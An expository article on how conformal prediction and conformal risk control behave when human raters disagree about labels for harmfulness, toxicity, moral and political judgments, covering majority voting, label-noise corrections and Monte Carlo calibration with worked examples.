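# Conformal guarantees when people disagree about the right label: calibrating AI on harmfulness, moral and political judgments

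## How a conformal guarantee depends on its labels

Conformal prediction is a statistical technique that expresses a predictive model's uncertainty by returning a set of answers instead of a single one. The set contains the label with a probability that the user picks in advance, say 90 percent. Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators began to develop the technique in the late 1990s. Machine-learning researchers adopted it because the guarantee holds for a finite number of examples and requires no knowledge of how the model works. More recently, they have applied it to large language models (LLMs) and to questions such as whether a text is toxic or an answer could do harm.

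Raters, the people who label examples, often disagree about whether a joke is harmful or a summary of a political quarrel is fair. Textbook examples mostly lack this difficulty, since hardly anyone disputes which digit a clear piece of handwriting shows. Somebody has to decide how to turn several ratings of one example into the label the method uses. That choice is called the label rule, and a certified error rate means different things under different label rules.

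### From scores to a prediction set

The most common version, split conformal prediction, starts from a finished model and a calibration set, which is a batch of labelled examples that played no part in training. Suppose the model sorts messages into harmless, borderline and harmful. Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, set out the procedure in a form that comes down to this:

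1. For every calibration message, compute a conformity score, a number that is high when the recorded label fits the model's output. A standard choice is simply the probability that the model gave to that label.
2. Choose an error rate α. Sort the n calibration scores and take the ⌊α(n + 1)⌋-th smallest as the threshold (the brackets mean rounding down).
3. For a new message, score each possible label in the same way. The prediction set consists of all labels whose score is at or above the threshold.

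The set then contains the new message's label with probability at least 1 − α.

Each calibration message's score is the probability the model gave to its recorded label. With 19 calibration messages and α = 0.1, the threshold is the second smallest score, because 0.1 × 20 = 2. If the two smallest scores are 0.08 and 0.21, the threshold is 0.21. If the model then gives a new message probabilities of 0.55 for harmful, 0.30 for borderline and 0.15 for harmless, the prediction set contains harmful and borderline.

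The 90 percent comes from counting ranks. The new message's unseen label also has a score, which brings the total to twenty with the 19 calibration scores. If nothing distinguishes the new message from the old ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the twenty (ties aside). The prediction set misses the label only when the new score is below the second smallest calibration score. This happens when the new score ranks lowest or second lowest of the twenty, which has a 2 in 20, or 10 percent, chance.

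The one real assumption is exchangeability, loosely stated as "nothing distinguishes the new message from the old ones." Examples are exchangeable if reordering them doesn't change their joint probability, so their order carries no information. Independent draws from a single source are exchangeable, as are draws without replacement from a finite set, but exchangeability is a weaker condition than either. It fails when the distribution of messages changes between calibration and use. For example, if a company calibrates a filter on messages from a quiet spring and deploys it in an election week, it has no guarantee for that week.

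The guarantee does not depend on the quality of the model. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves it for any score function, even when the model fits the data very poorly. (Its scores are higher for labels that fit worse, so in the example above the threshold would be the 18th smallest of 19 scores. The method is otherwise the same.) A bad model produces larger sets. If it gives low probability to many recorded labels, the threshold drops and nearly every label is included. Too few examples have a similar effect. At α = 0.1, a calibration set of fewer than nine messages leaves no usable threshold, so the method always returns every label. That set is sure to contain the recorded label, but it tells the user nothing.

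### Bounding a loss

A content filter usually lets a text through or blocks it, rather than outputting a set of labels, and its owner wants to know how often harmful texts get through. For such cases, *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends the technique from missed labels to any loss that meets a few conditions. The system needs a parameter, usually written λ, that makes it more cautious as it increases. The loss on each example must have an upper limit and must never rise as λ increases. For the filter, let the loss be 1 if the text is labeled "harmful" and gets through, and 0 otherwise. Making the filter stricter never lets through a text that was already blocked, so this loss never rises.

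For losses between 0 and 1 the rule is to choose the least cautious setting at which

(n × empirical risk + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where the empirical risk is the average loss on the n calibration examples. With 99 examples and α = 0.1, the losses plus one, divided by 100, must not exceed 0.1. The calibration losses may therefore add up to 9 at most. The expected loss on the next text is then no more than 0.1.

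The extra 1 stands for the text that nobody has labelled yet. If its loss were known, one could choose the least cautious setting at which the average loss over all n + 1 examples is at most α. By exchangeability, the new text is equally likely to be any of those examples, so its expected loss at this setting is also at most α. Because its loss is unknown, the rule assumes the worst possible value, 1, which can make the setting more cautious but never less. More caution never raises the loss, so the bound still holds. Under mild further conditions, the expected loss is also at least α − 2/(n + 1), which is 0.08 in the example, so the rule is not much more cautious than it needs to be.

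Split conformal prediction is the special case in which the loss is 1 when the set misses the label and 0 otherwise. For the 19 messages earlier, the rule allows one miss, so the threshold is again the second smallest score.

The guarantee requires that more caution never raises the loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to the maximum, whatever α the user chose. A standard repair replaces each example's loss at a given setting with its largest loss at that setting or any stricter one. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this with correcting only the average loss, which inflates the risk less but has a guarantee that holds only as the number of examples grows without limit. The error rate on the cases a system decides itself can rise or fall as the system becomes more cautious, so systems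 that pass hard cases to a person need separate treatment.

The filter's loss above counts the harmful texts that get through as a share of all texts. If only 5 of the 99 calibration texts are labelled "harmful", a filter that blocks nothing has a total loss of 5, which is under the permitted 9, so it passes. To bound the share of harmful texts that get through, one has to calibrate only on texts labelled harmful. The labels then determine which texts are counted as well as which of those are errors.

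### What the probability averages over

The 90 percent coverage is an average over random draws of both the calibration set and the new case. A company has only one calibration set and wants to know how much coverage the threshold set from it will give on new cases, which may be above or below 90 percent.

Angelopoulos and colleagues' textbook gives the exact distribution of coverage across calibration sets, assuming independent draws from one source and scores without ties. When (1 − α)(n + 1) is a whole number, coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters (1 − α)(n + 1) and α(n + 1). With 19 calibration messages and α = 0.1, the parameters are 18 and 2. The mean is the guaranteed 0.9, but the standard deviation is about 0.065. This distribution implies that about 42 percent of calibration sets produce a threshold with coverage below 90 percent, and about one in twelve produce a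 threshold with coverage below 80 percent. With 99 examples the standard deviation falls to 0.03, and with 999 to just under 0.01.

Experiments with conformal risk control show the same scatter. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues calibrated a system that marks polyps in images of the gut, with a target of missing at most 10 percent of polyp pixels. They repeated this over 1,000 random splits of the data, each with 1,000 images for calibration and 781 for testing. The average miss rate was 9.87 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. Part of that scatter comes from the limited number of test images. Many individual splits must have exceeded 10 percent, but that doesn't violate the guarantee, which applies to the average.

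A stricter kind of guarantee requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the error rate from then on stays at or below α, where δ is a second small number that the user chooses. Split conformal prediction can meet this requirement by running at a somewhat more cautious level than α, which requires more data or produces larger sets. With 19 messages, no threshold taken from the calibration scores gives 90 percent coverage with 95 percent confidence. Even the lowest of the 19 scores reaches only about 86 percent confidence, and reaching 95 percent takes 29 messages. This guarantee also requires the draws to be independent, not just exchangeable, because the distribution of the calibration scores has to approach the true distribution as their number grows.

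Both kinds of guarantee still average over cases, which is called marginal coverage. Conditional coverage would hold within a particular group or for a particular input. Suppose that four fifths of the messages are easy and the set contains the label for 95 percent of them, but for only 70 percent of the remaining fifth. Overall coverage is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90. A 90 percent guarantee is therefore valid, even though the set misses the label for 30 percent of the harder messages, three times the overall rate.

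If the groups are known beforehand, one can compute a separate threshold from each group's calibration examples, and the guarantee then holds within each group. Each group needs enough examples of its own. A similar split by label gives one guarantee for messages labelled harmful and another for those labelled harmless. No method can give a useful guarantee for every single input, however. The textbook contains a proof that a method that did so for every possible data distribution would have to include each possible label, however absurd, with probability at least 1 − α. The proof applies where any one exact input has probability zero, which is nearly true of texts because they rarely repeat word for word. With α = 0.1, a method could meet the same guarantee by ignoring the data and returning all labels 90 percent of the time and none the other 10 percent.

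### Where the label enters

These methods use the label only to compute each calibration example's score or loss. The proofs take the label as given, and the methods don't check it against anything else. An "error" is therefore a departure from the recorded label.

Suppose ten raters have judged each of 99 texts. At a certain setting, the filter lets through 20 texts that four of the ten raters called harmful. The other texts it lets through are ones that all ten called harmless. Under a majority rule, the 20 texts are labelled harmless, so the losses add up to 0 and the left-hand side of the conformal rule is 1/100. If the loss is the share of raters who called the text harmful, the losses add up to 8 and the left-hand side is 9/100. If one rater calling a text harmful is enough to label it harmful, the losses add up to 20 and the left-hand side is 21/100. With α = 0.1, the same setting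 passes under the first two label rules and fails under the third. All three calculations are correct, and conformal theory gives no basis for choosing among them.

The exchangeability assumption applies to pairs of text and label, so the new text's label must be produced in the same way as the old ones. The guarantee is therefore about the label that the same process would have recorded. If the company hires raters in another country or rewrites the instructions about what counts as harassment, the bound no longer applies to labels made under the new arrangement, even if the stream of messages has not changed.

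Stutz and colleagues point out that calibrating on voted labels yields a guarantee only about votes. They find that many well-known datasets, including the image collection ImageNet, use such labels. In their medical case study, coverage fell below the guaranteed level when they checked it against the experts' own annotations. They also note that a guarantee about the true distribution of labels is impossible when nobody observes labels drawn from it. This is a practical limitation for skin conditions, where a biopsy might in principle settle the correct label, but it is unclear what could settle a moral or political judgment.

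### Bounds on toxicity, harmlessness and agreement

Proposals to use these bounds on contested judgments have multiplied since 2025. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) addresses replies that are rare but very toxic. A bound on average toxicity does little to limit them because most output is harmless. The paper instead bounds the tail, for instance the mean toxicity of the worst tenth of cases, with probability 1 − δ over the calibration data. The system samples several replies to a prompt and keeps those whose automatic toxicity score is below a cut-off. Human ratings of the replies in the calibration set determine how high the cut-off can be, and each prompt is represented by the worst human rating among the replies kept. The bound holds however poorly the automatic score matches the human ratings, but a poor match means the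 system has to sample more replies before one passes.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they treat the human score as the ground truth. They suggest averaging over raters, which is possible with a public collection of two million online comments, each rated by up to ten people. An average of 0.3 may mean that everybody found a comment mildly unpleasant, or that three people in ten found it intolerable and seven saw nothing wrong, and the bound treats the two cases alike. To save money, the experiments used the toxicity classifier Detoxify in place of human raters, and versions of it retrained on skewed data to produce the automatic score. On replies by Llama 2 7B to prompts from a sample of 10,000, the method kept the tail risk at its target. This is decent evidence that the calibration works, but it shows little about what people would have thought of the replies. The main version of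 the bound holds only asymptotically; two variants hold for finite samples but are more cautious and cost more.

Kang, Chen and Li (2026), in *C-SafeGen*, define risk without human labels. Risk is 1 minus the "safe" score that a guardrail model, an automatic classifier of unsafe content, gives to a reply. Their system checks each claim as the LLM writes the reply and goes back to rewrite claims that look unsafe. The certificate is a high-probability upper bound on risk, so if the classifier mistakes a dialect for abuse or misses a veiled threat, the bound includes that error. Joshi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MultiRisk*, set several thresholds in order of priority to keep answers helpful under two safety constraints and one on uncertainty. On a public safety dataset, they held each risk close to its target, using scores from an LLM judge and from a filter that measures how improbable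 a text is. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists further uses, including the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness and the escalation of uncertain verdicts from a weak judge to a stronger one.

Much of the recent work concerns LLM judges, which grade the output of other LLMs in place of people. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) puts an interval around the judge's grade that should contain the "ground truth" rating, and *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) does the same for panels of LLM judges, with the "true score" as the target. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) checks coverage against human ratings of machine-written summaries and reports that it held for all 16 combinations of judge and criterion at each of four error rates, roughly as the theorem implies. The more informative result is that prediction set size depended far more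 on the criterion than on the judge.

The idea of a true score is hard to take literally for a grade on a five-point scale, and some papers describe their guarantees more carefully. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) tries to make guarantees of agreement with humans more robust. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) also guarantees agreement between humans and LLMs, and explicitly warns against reading its guarantees as "absolute correctness certificates". This wording matches what the proofs establish, but it leaves open which humans the judge should agree with, and how much agreement with them means when they disagree with each other.

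### Five views of the label

There are five views of what the recorded label represents. The view closest to ordinary practice is that a disputed case has a right answer that some raters missed, and that a good label rule recovers it from their ratings. The second calibrates to the spread of opinion, drawing labels from the rater distribution, which is the share of a population of raters who would give each answer. The third is more permissive and holds that a question can have several acceptable answers, so the label becomes a set of candidates. The fourth drops the claim to correctness and takes the guarantee to mean agreement with a named group of judges, whose selection then needs its own defence. The fifth and most sceptical view is that no panel can certify a value judgment, however large the calibration set and however small the α.

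## The view that there is a right answer and disagreement is error

Much of the disagreement among raters is plain error. People who label hundreds of texts at a sitting get tired, overlook a "not" or click the wrong box. Others lack relevant knowledge. A rater who doesn't know that neo-Nazis use the number 88 as a code will pass a message that a colleague flags, and will probably change her mind once somebody explains it. A written policy can also settle a case. If the rules exempt news reports that quote a slur, a rater who flagged such a report misapplied them, and a senior reviewer can correct the label without taking a side in any moral dispute.

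Raters make mistakes even when everyone agrees that a right answer exists. Einbinder, Feldman and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction*, used 10,000 small photographs of cats, ships and eight other kinds of object, each labelled by about 50 people. A single rater's label differed from the majority's on roughly 5 percent of the images. In a harder task, where a photograph could show any of 80 kinds of object, individual raters missed or wrongly added about 1.75 labels per image. Raters presumably make similar mistakes when they label harassment, but how much of the disagreement about harm those mistakes explain is a separate, empirical question.

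Statisticians call such mistakes label noise. On this view, the label rule should remove as much noise as it can, and the calibration should allow for the rest.

### Majority voting

The classic argument for majority voting is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, it concerns a choice between two answers and assumes that voters are independent and competent, meaning that each is more likely to be right than wrong. Under these assumptions, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, with its chance of being right approaching certainty.

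If three independent raters are each right 70 percent of the time, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4 percent of the time. With eleven such raters, the majority is right about 92 percent of the time. But if each rater is right less than half the time, adding raters makes the majority less accurate. When each is right 40 percent of the time, the majority of three raters is right with probability 0.064 + 0.288 = 0.352, and the majority of eleven is right only about 25 percent of the time.

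Few raters are wrong about most texts, but they can easily be wrong about most texts of a particular kind. Suppose that a fifth of the texts are in a dialect that the raters don't know, and that each rater is right on 90 percent of the ordinary texts and 20 percent of the dialect ones. Overall, each rater is right 76 percent of the time. If their errors were independent across all the texts, the majority of three such raters would be right 85.5 percent of the time, and a large panel would approach 100 percent. Because the errors are concentrated in the dialect texts, three raters reach only 79.8 percent, and large panels level off at about 80. On the dialect texts, the majority of three is right 10.4 percent of the time, about half as often as a single rater, and a large panel is almost always wrong.

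Voting therefore cancels out the mistakes that raters make independently but amplifies the ones they share. The voted labels also look more trustworthy than they are, because the raters mostly agree on the dialect texts.

### Estimating each rater's errors

A majority vote gives a careful rater and a careless one the same weight. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a model that estimates how often each observer errs, and in which direction, even when nobody knows the true answer. Their examples came from patient records. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* applies the model to anaesthetists' ratings of patients' health and dentists' assessments of teeth.

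The model assumes that every example has one true category and that each category has a certain frequency. Each rater has a table of error rates, such as the chance of answering "harmless" when the truth is "harmful". Once the true category is fixed, the raters answer independently of each other. The documentation of the statistical language Stan gives the probability of all the ratings of one example as

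Σₖ πₖ ∏ⱼ θⱼ,ₖ(yⱼ),

where πₖ is the frequency of category k and θⱼ,ₖ(yⱼ) is the chance that rater j gives the answer yⱼ when the truth is k. The fitting procedure, called expectation–maximization, goes back and forth between two calculations. Starting from rough guesses at the true categories, usually the vote shares, it estimates the category frequencies and each rater's error rates. With those it recalculates how probable each category is for each example, and it repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing.

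Suppose the fit shows that a fifth of the texts are harmful. Rater A flags 90 percent of the harmful texts and 5 percent of the harmless ones, while raters B and C each flag 60 percent of the harmful and 30 percent of the harmless. A flags a new text, and B and C do not. The weight for "harmful" is 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0288, and for "harmless" it is 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.0196. Under the model, the chance that the text is harmful is about 60 percent, even though two of the three raters did not flag it.

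This improves on counting votes when raters differ in skill, but the model learns about skill only from patterns of agreement. Swapping the two true categories, along with every rater's error rates, gives the ratings exactly the same probability, so the ratings alone can't show which solution is correct. Starting from the vote shares leads to the solution in which most raters do well, so the method relies on the same competence assumption as the jury theorem.

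The independence assumption is a problem when raters hold different standards. If seven raters apply a broad idea of harassment without error, and three apply a narrow one without error, the vote is seven to three on every text where the two ideas conflict. The model fits this pattern by assigning the seven perfect records and the three a high rate of missed harassment, though the three may have made no mistakes. Its estimates are then nearly certain on exactly the texts where the groups disagree.

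### How wrong labels change a prediction set

Some labels in the calibration set will be wrong, whatever rule a company uses to choose them. The conformal guarantee still holds for the recorded label, but on this view the user wants a prediction set that contains the right answer.

Random mistakes usually make the sets too large. A label picked by accident tends to have a low conformity score, and enough low scores pull the threshold down, which lets more labels into the sets. Suppose one recorded label in ten is a random draw from harmless, borderline and harmful, the rest are right, and the prediction sets contain 1.5 of the three labels on average. A random label then falls inside the set half the time. If the sets contain the recorded label 90 percent of the time, and the right answer a fraction c of the time, then 0.9 = 0.9c + 0.1 × 0.5, so c is 94.4 percent.

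Einbinder and colleagues prove a general version. Their condition is that, for every threshold, the recorded label's conformity score is at least as likely to fall below it as the right label's score. Calibration ensures that the recorded label's score falls below the chosen threshold with probability at most α, so the same bound holds for the right label. Nobody can check the condition directly without knowing the right labels, so they work out cases in which it holds.

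When raters choose among several labels, the prediction sets keep their coverage of the right answer if they contain the labels most likely to be recorded and the noise moves each text's label probabilities closer to equality without changing their order. If each text has a single right answer, keeping the order means that raters must choose that answer at least as often as any other label on every text. With two labels, this is nearly the competence premise of the jury theorem applied to each text separately, and it fails on the dialect texts. For numerical ratings, it is sufficient that the noise is symmetric around zero, the true values have a symmetric distribution with a single peak, and the interval contains the true median.

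The experiments mostly agree with the theory. On the photographs of ten kinds of object, Einbinder and colleagues calibrated with one rater's label per image and tested against the majority label from about 50 raters. Coverage was about 93 percent, above the intended 90. Feldman, Einbinder and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Dispersive Label Noise* that users can feel safe with noisy labels as long as they can rule out adversarial noise.

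The exception is more common than the word "adversarial" suggests. In simulated data with ten classes, Einbinder and colleagues changed 5 percent of the labels. When the changes were uniformly random, a classifier given the true probabilities covered the right label about 94 percent of the time. When labels were changed from the rarest class to the most frequent one, coverage fell below the 90 percent target. They note that this pattern is not uncommon in medicine, where a rater is likely to mark a rare abnormality as normal. Veiled abuse is a close parallel, since harmful messages are usually rare and a rater who misses the allusion will call the message harmless.

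Suppose that 8 texts in 100 contain veiled abuse, but the raters label all 8 harmless and the model agrees so confidently that its prediction sets for them contain only "harmless". Those 8 wrong labels count as covered, so the sets need to contain only 82 of the other 92 recorded labels to reach 90 percent coverage. If those 92 labels are all right, the sets contain the right answer for 82 texts in 100, although the certified coverage is still 90 percent. More raters would not help, because voting removes scattered mistakes, which make the sets larger, and keeps shared mistakes, which can make them too small.

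Numerical ratings can go wrong in the same way. When Einbinder and colleagues pulled simulated values towards their mean, or shifted them all upwards, the intervals contained the true value too rarely. Raters who avoid both ends of a five-point harm scale would also pull ratings towards the mean.

If a filter bounds the harmful texts that get through as a share of all texts, even random labelling mistakes can push the real rate above the bound when they all go one way. Suppose raters overlook a third of the harmful texts, regardless of content, and never label a harmless text harmful. The recorded loss is then two thirds of the real one, so a certified bound of 10 percent allows a real rate of 15 percent. Calibrating only on texts labelled harmful avoids this error, because when raters overlook texts at random, the ones they do label harmful still represent all harmful texts.

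### Correcting for known errors

Calibration can correct for labelling mistakes if someone knows how often each kind occurs. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (Sesia, Wang and Tong, 2023) defines a coverage inflation factor, the difference between coverage of the right label and coverage of the recorded one, which can be positive or negative. The factor is estimated from an error matrix M, whose entries give the probability of each right label given each recorded label.

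The idea needs only two equations when there are two labels. Say that 90 percent of the texts recorded as harmful are really harmful, as are 5 percent of those recorded as harmless. At some threshold, let a be the share of truly harmful texts whose prediction set contains "harmful", and b the same share among truly harmless texts. Neither is observable, but the corresponding shares for the recorded labels are. If these come out at 83 percent and 23.5 percent, then

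0.90a + 0.10b = 0.83
0.05a + 0.95b = 0.235

and the solution is a = 0.90 and b = 0.20. The threshold looks too strict, with 83 percent coverage of the texts recorded as harmful, yet it covers the truly harmful ones at exactly the intended rate. With more labels, inverting the matrix does the same job. The method then chooses the strictest threshold at which the corrected coverage reaches 1 − α plus a margin for sampling error. The resulting guarantee holds separately for each right label and does not depend on how accurate the classifier is.

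It does assume that, given the right answer, the recorded label doesn't depend on anything else in the text. A rater can miss 10 percent of harmful messages, as long as they miss ironic ones no more often than blunt ones. This is hard to believe of harassment or hate speech, where the cases people miss are the indirect ones.

Penso, Goldberger and Fetaya (2025) tested such corrections on standard image collections in *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels*. They gave each calibration label a 0.2 probability of being replaced by one drawn at random from all the classes. They aimed for 90 percent coverage and averaged the results over 1,000 random splits of the data. The results with one common score, for collections with 10 and 100 classes, were as follows.

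| Calibration | Labels per set, 10 classes | Coverage | Labels per set, 100 classes | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean labels | 1.1 | 90.0% | 6.5 | 90.0% |
| Noisy labels, no correction | 5.1 | 99.9% | 50.5 | 99.8% |
| Correction without a safety margin | 1.1 | 90.1% | 6.4 | 89.9% |
| Correction with the margin of Sesia and colleagues | 1.5 | 96.0% | 100.0 | 100.0% |
| Correction with the margin of Penso and colleagues | 1.3 | 94.4% | 9.0 | 93.0% |

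The uncorrected sets are so large because a fifth of the labels are random. Even sets that always contain the right answer must also include half of the random labels to reach 90 percent, which takes about half of all the classes. The correction brings the sets back to almost their original size. A guarantee requires an extra margin, and with 100 classes Sesia and colleagues' margin is so wide that their method returns every class. Their guarantee averages over calibration sets, while Penso and colleagues' guarantee holds for all but one calibration set in a thousand. Penso and colleagues' margin stays small with many classes only because the noise is uniform.

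Penso and colleagues created the noise themselves and gave the correction its exact rate. *When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?* (2026) later did the same with Californian census data, where another correction reduced coverage from 93.1 to 90.7 percent at a contamination level of 0.2. Sesia and colleagues came closer to real disagreement by drawing one label per photograph from those given by about 50 raters. About 95.4 percent of the drawn labels matched the official label. Standard calibration gave prediction sets that were too large, and the correction made them smaller while keeping their coverage. However, the researchers set the noise rate by comparing the raters' labels with the official ones. In another version, they estimated it partly from extra images with clean labels, one for every ten noisy calibration images.

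### Where the error matrix comes from

The error matrix is sometimes known. *Privacy-Preserving Conformal Prediction Under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) deals with labels whose noise has a known distribution, because people deliberately randomize their answers to protect their privacy. In ordinary rating, nobody designs the noise. *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) notes that the entries of the matrix could be found by counting if clean labels were available, but that they are not.

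Penso and colleagues point to techniques that estimate the noise rate from noisy labels alone, without a clean sample. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) describes the existing estimators as fragile, since one poor estimate at a single point can spoil the whole matrix, and as lacking finite-sample guarantees. It offers a method meant to provide those guarantees. Better estimators would help with photographs, but any estimator that works without clean labels has to assume something about how the right answer shows up in the data, and people dispute that assumption on value questions.

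When 60 percent of raters call a group of texts harmful and 40 percent call them harmless, two different error matrices can explain the split. The texts may be harmful, with raters missing such harm 40 percent of the time, or harmless, with raters raising a false alarm 60 percent of the time. The two matrices lead to opposite corrections. An analyst who prefers the first because raters are usually right is assuming that they are competent on these texts, which nobody has measured. Test questions with known answers don't solve this problem, because somebody had to decide those answers too.

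A company can partly address this by asking only whether a message breaks, say, rule 4 of its policy. The people in charge of the policy can settle that, so their careful rulings on a few hundred messages can serve as the clean sample. The corrected guarantee then applies to how often the prediction set contains the ruling they would have given. The view is strongest in cases like this, which include much of content moderation, but the guarantee doesn't establish that rule 4 prohibits the right messages.

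Someone who thinks that moral questions have right answers may want more than this. *Voting in Search of the Public Good* applies jury theorems to the question of which of two policies better promotes the public good. The majority is very likely to choose the better policy if the group is large, its members are on average a little better than chance, and each follows their own best judgment instead of voting with a faction. The paper first examines what the public good might consist in. This step is necessary because "better than chance" has no meaning until there is something to be right about, and raters who disagree about what counts as harm have not settled what that is.

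Belief in moral truth doesn't give much support to labels set by majority vote either. Large majorities have accepted slavery and other practices that almost everyone now condemns. If there was a right answer, those majorities shared an error, and polling more of the same people would have produced the same wrong answer.

Einbinder and colleagues also ran an experiment on a question of taste, using photographs that about 200 people had scored for beauty from 1 to 10. They treated the average of all the scores as the truth and the average of ten randomly chosen raters as the noisy label. Intervals calibrated on the ten-rater averages were wider than necessary and contained the full average more often than the intended 90 percent. The finding is useful to anyone who has only ten raters and wants to predict the average score of two hundred. The "error" in the ten raters' average was its distance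 from the larger panel's average, and the experiment had no other standard of beauty to test either average against.

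## The view that the spread of opinion is the thing to calibrate to

Some disagreement remains after everyone has read the policy, reconsidered the case and heard the other side. For example, two careful raters may still differ over whether a joke about a religion is harmful. Stutz and colleagues describe much of the disagreement in dermatology as similar, in that collecting more opinions on the same photographs would probably not reduce it. On the second view of the label, a good label rule preserves such a split. If 70 percent of a population would call the joke harmless and 30 percent would call it harmful, those shares are the correct record of the case. A calibration set that lists the joke only as "harmless" discards the ratings that show this split.

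### Voted and aggregated coverage

Take a population of texts with two possible labels. On 60 percent of the texts all raters agree, and on the other 40 percent they split 70 to 30. Suppose that a model knows the winner of every vote and returns a prediction set with only that label in it. Its voted coverage, meaning how often the set contains the voted label, is 100 percent. Its aggregated coverage, meaning how often the set contains a label drawn from the rater distribution, is

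0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88.

For a randomly chosen text and rater, the prediction set omits the rater's answer 12 percent of the time, always on a disputed text. Testing against majority-vote labels would show no errors, even if the disputed texts split 51 to 49 and aggregated coverage fell to 80.4 percent.

To reach 90 percent aggregated coverage in the 70/30 case, the model has to add the minority label on a sixth of the disputed texts, because 0.4 × 0.3 × 1/6 = 0.02. A target of 95 percent requires both labels on about 58 percent of them. The sets become larger and less informative, which on this view is right, because giving a single label overstated the agreement among people.

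### Calibrating on sampled labels

Stutz and colleagues designed a method that aims at aggregated coverage, which they call Monte Carlo conformal prediction because it relies on random sampling. It changes only how the threshold is computed:

1. Turn the ratings of each calibration text into plausibilities, which are numbers that add up to 1 over the possible labels. If every rater gave one label, the plausibility of a label can simply be the share of raters who chose it.
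2. For each of the n texts, draw m labels at random in proportion to the plausibilities. A text with shares of 0.7 and 0.3 will yield about seven majority labels and three minority labels in ten draws.
3. Compute the conformity score of every draw. Out of these m × n scores, take the (⌊αm(n + 1)⌋ − m + 1)-th smallest as the threshold.

With 19 texts and α = 0.1, drawing one label per text sets the threshold at the second smallest of 19 scores, as in ordinary split conformal prediction. Drawing ten labels per text sets it at the eleventh smallest of 190. Minority labels usually have low scores, so including them lowers the threshold and lets more labels into the prediction sets.

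When m = 1, the usual proof applies unchanged. Each calibration text has one label drawn from its rater distribution, and a label drawn the same way for the new text would be exchangeable with the others, so aggregated coverage is at least 1 − α. Einbinder and colleagues in effect ran this procedure with one rater's label per photograph, and their sets covered the majority label about three percentage points more often than intended. This is excess coverage caused by noisy labels if disagreement is error, but not if the spread of opinion is the target, because the 90 percent guarantee then applies to individual raters' answers.

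When each calibration text gets a single drawn label, the threshold depends partly on luck, because a disputed text may enter the calibration set with either its majority or its minority label. Drawing m labels per text makes the threshold steadier but invalidates the proof. The pool then holds m copies of every calibration text and only one of the new text, so the new text's score is no longer equally likely to have any rank.

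Stutz and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the draws one at a time. For the first draw of every calibration text, they compute the share of the n + 1 scores, including the new one, that are at or below the new label's score. This share is a p-value because, for the label the new text really receives, it is α or less with probability at most α. Each further draw gives another p-value. The threshold in step 3 keeps exactly the labels whose average p-value is above α.

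An average of p-values need not be a p-value. Suppose that with probability 0.8, two p-values are equal and lie anywhere between 0.2 and 1. With probability 0.2, both lie between 0 and 0.2 and add up to 0.2. Each is at most 0.1 in 10 percent of cases, as a p-value should be. But their average is exactly 0.1 whenever both are low, which happens in 20 percent of cases. By a standard theorem, averaging can at most double the error rate, however the p-values depend on each other. Stutz and colleagues therefore prove a guarantee of 1 − 2α for two or more draws, which is 80 percent when the target is 90 percent.

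In their experiments, average coverage stayed close to 1 − α anyway. For users who need a proof, they offer a second version that estimates the distribution of the averaged p-value. It sets aside k of the calibration texts, draws one label for each, and computes that label's averaged p-value against the remaining texts. These k values show how low an averaged p-value must be to rank among the lowest 10 percent. Because k is finite, the method adds a safety margin of √(ln(2/δ) / 2k), and the guaranteed coverage becomes (1 − α)(1 − δ). With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, that is 89.1 percent.

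This version requires the texts to be drawn independently, and the margin can be large. With k = 500 the margin is 0.073, so the method drops a label only if its averaged p-value ranks in roughly the lowest 2.7 percent. With k = 5,000 the margin is 0.023.

Conformal risk control gives the full guarantee without the extra split. The loss on a text is the share of its m draws that the prediction set leaves out. This loss lies between 0 and 1 and never rises as the set grows. Its expected value on a new text is the chance that a label drawn from the rater distribution falls outside the set. In the example with 19 texts and ten draws each, at most ten of the 190 scores lie below the threshold, so the losses add up to at most 1. Since (1 + 1)/20 = 0.1, this satisfies the risk-control rule at α = 0.1. The same arithmetic works for any n and m. The procedure therefore meets the original target,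 and the doubled error rate comes from the proof by p-values.

Either way, the guarantee holds on average over texts and over the labels raters would give them, so the set for a particular disputed text may leave out some of the answers raters chose.

### The dermatology study

The main test by Stutz and colleagues used 1,949 cases with up to six photographs each and 419 possible skin conditions. Dermatologists had given differential diagnoses, which rank only the conditions a doctor considers plausible. To turn the rankings into plausibilities, the researchers gave a condition a weight of 1 for first place, 1/2 for second place and so on, divided the weight among conditions tied at the same rank, and rescaled the totals to add up to 1.

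For example, if one doctor ranks eczema first and psoriasis second, and another lists only psoriasis, weighting by inverse rank gives eczema a total of 1 and psoriasis 1.5, which normalize to plausibilities of 0.4 and 0.6. These are not shares of doctors, since each doctor could name several conditions, and a different weighting would produce different plausibilities. Weighting by inverse rank is still a choice of label rule, as taking the majority is, and the guarantee depends on it just as much.

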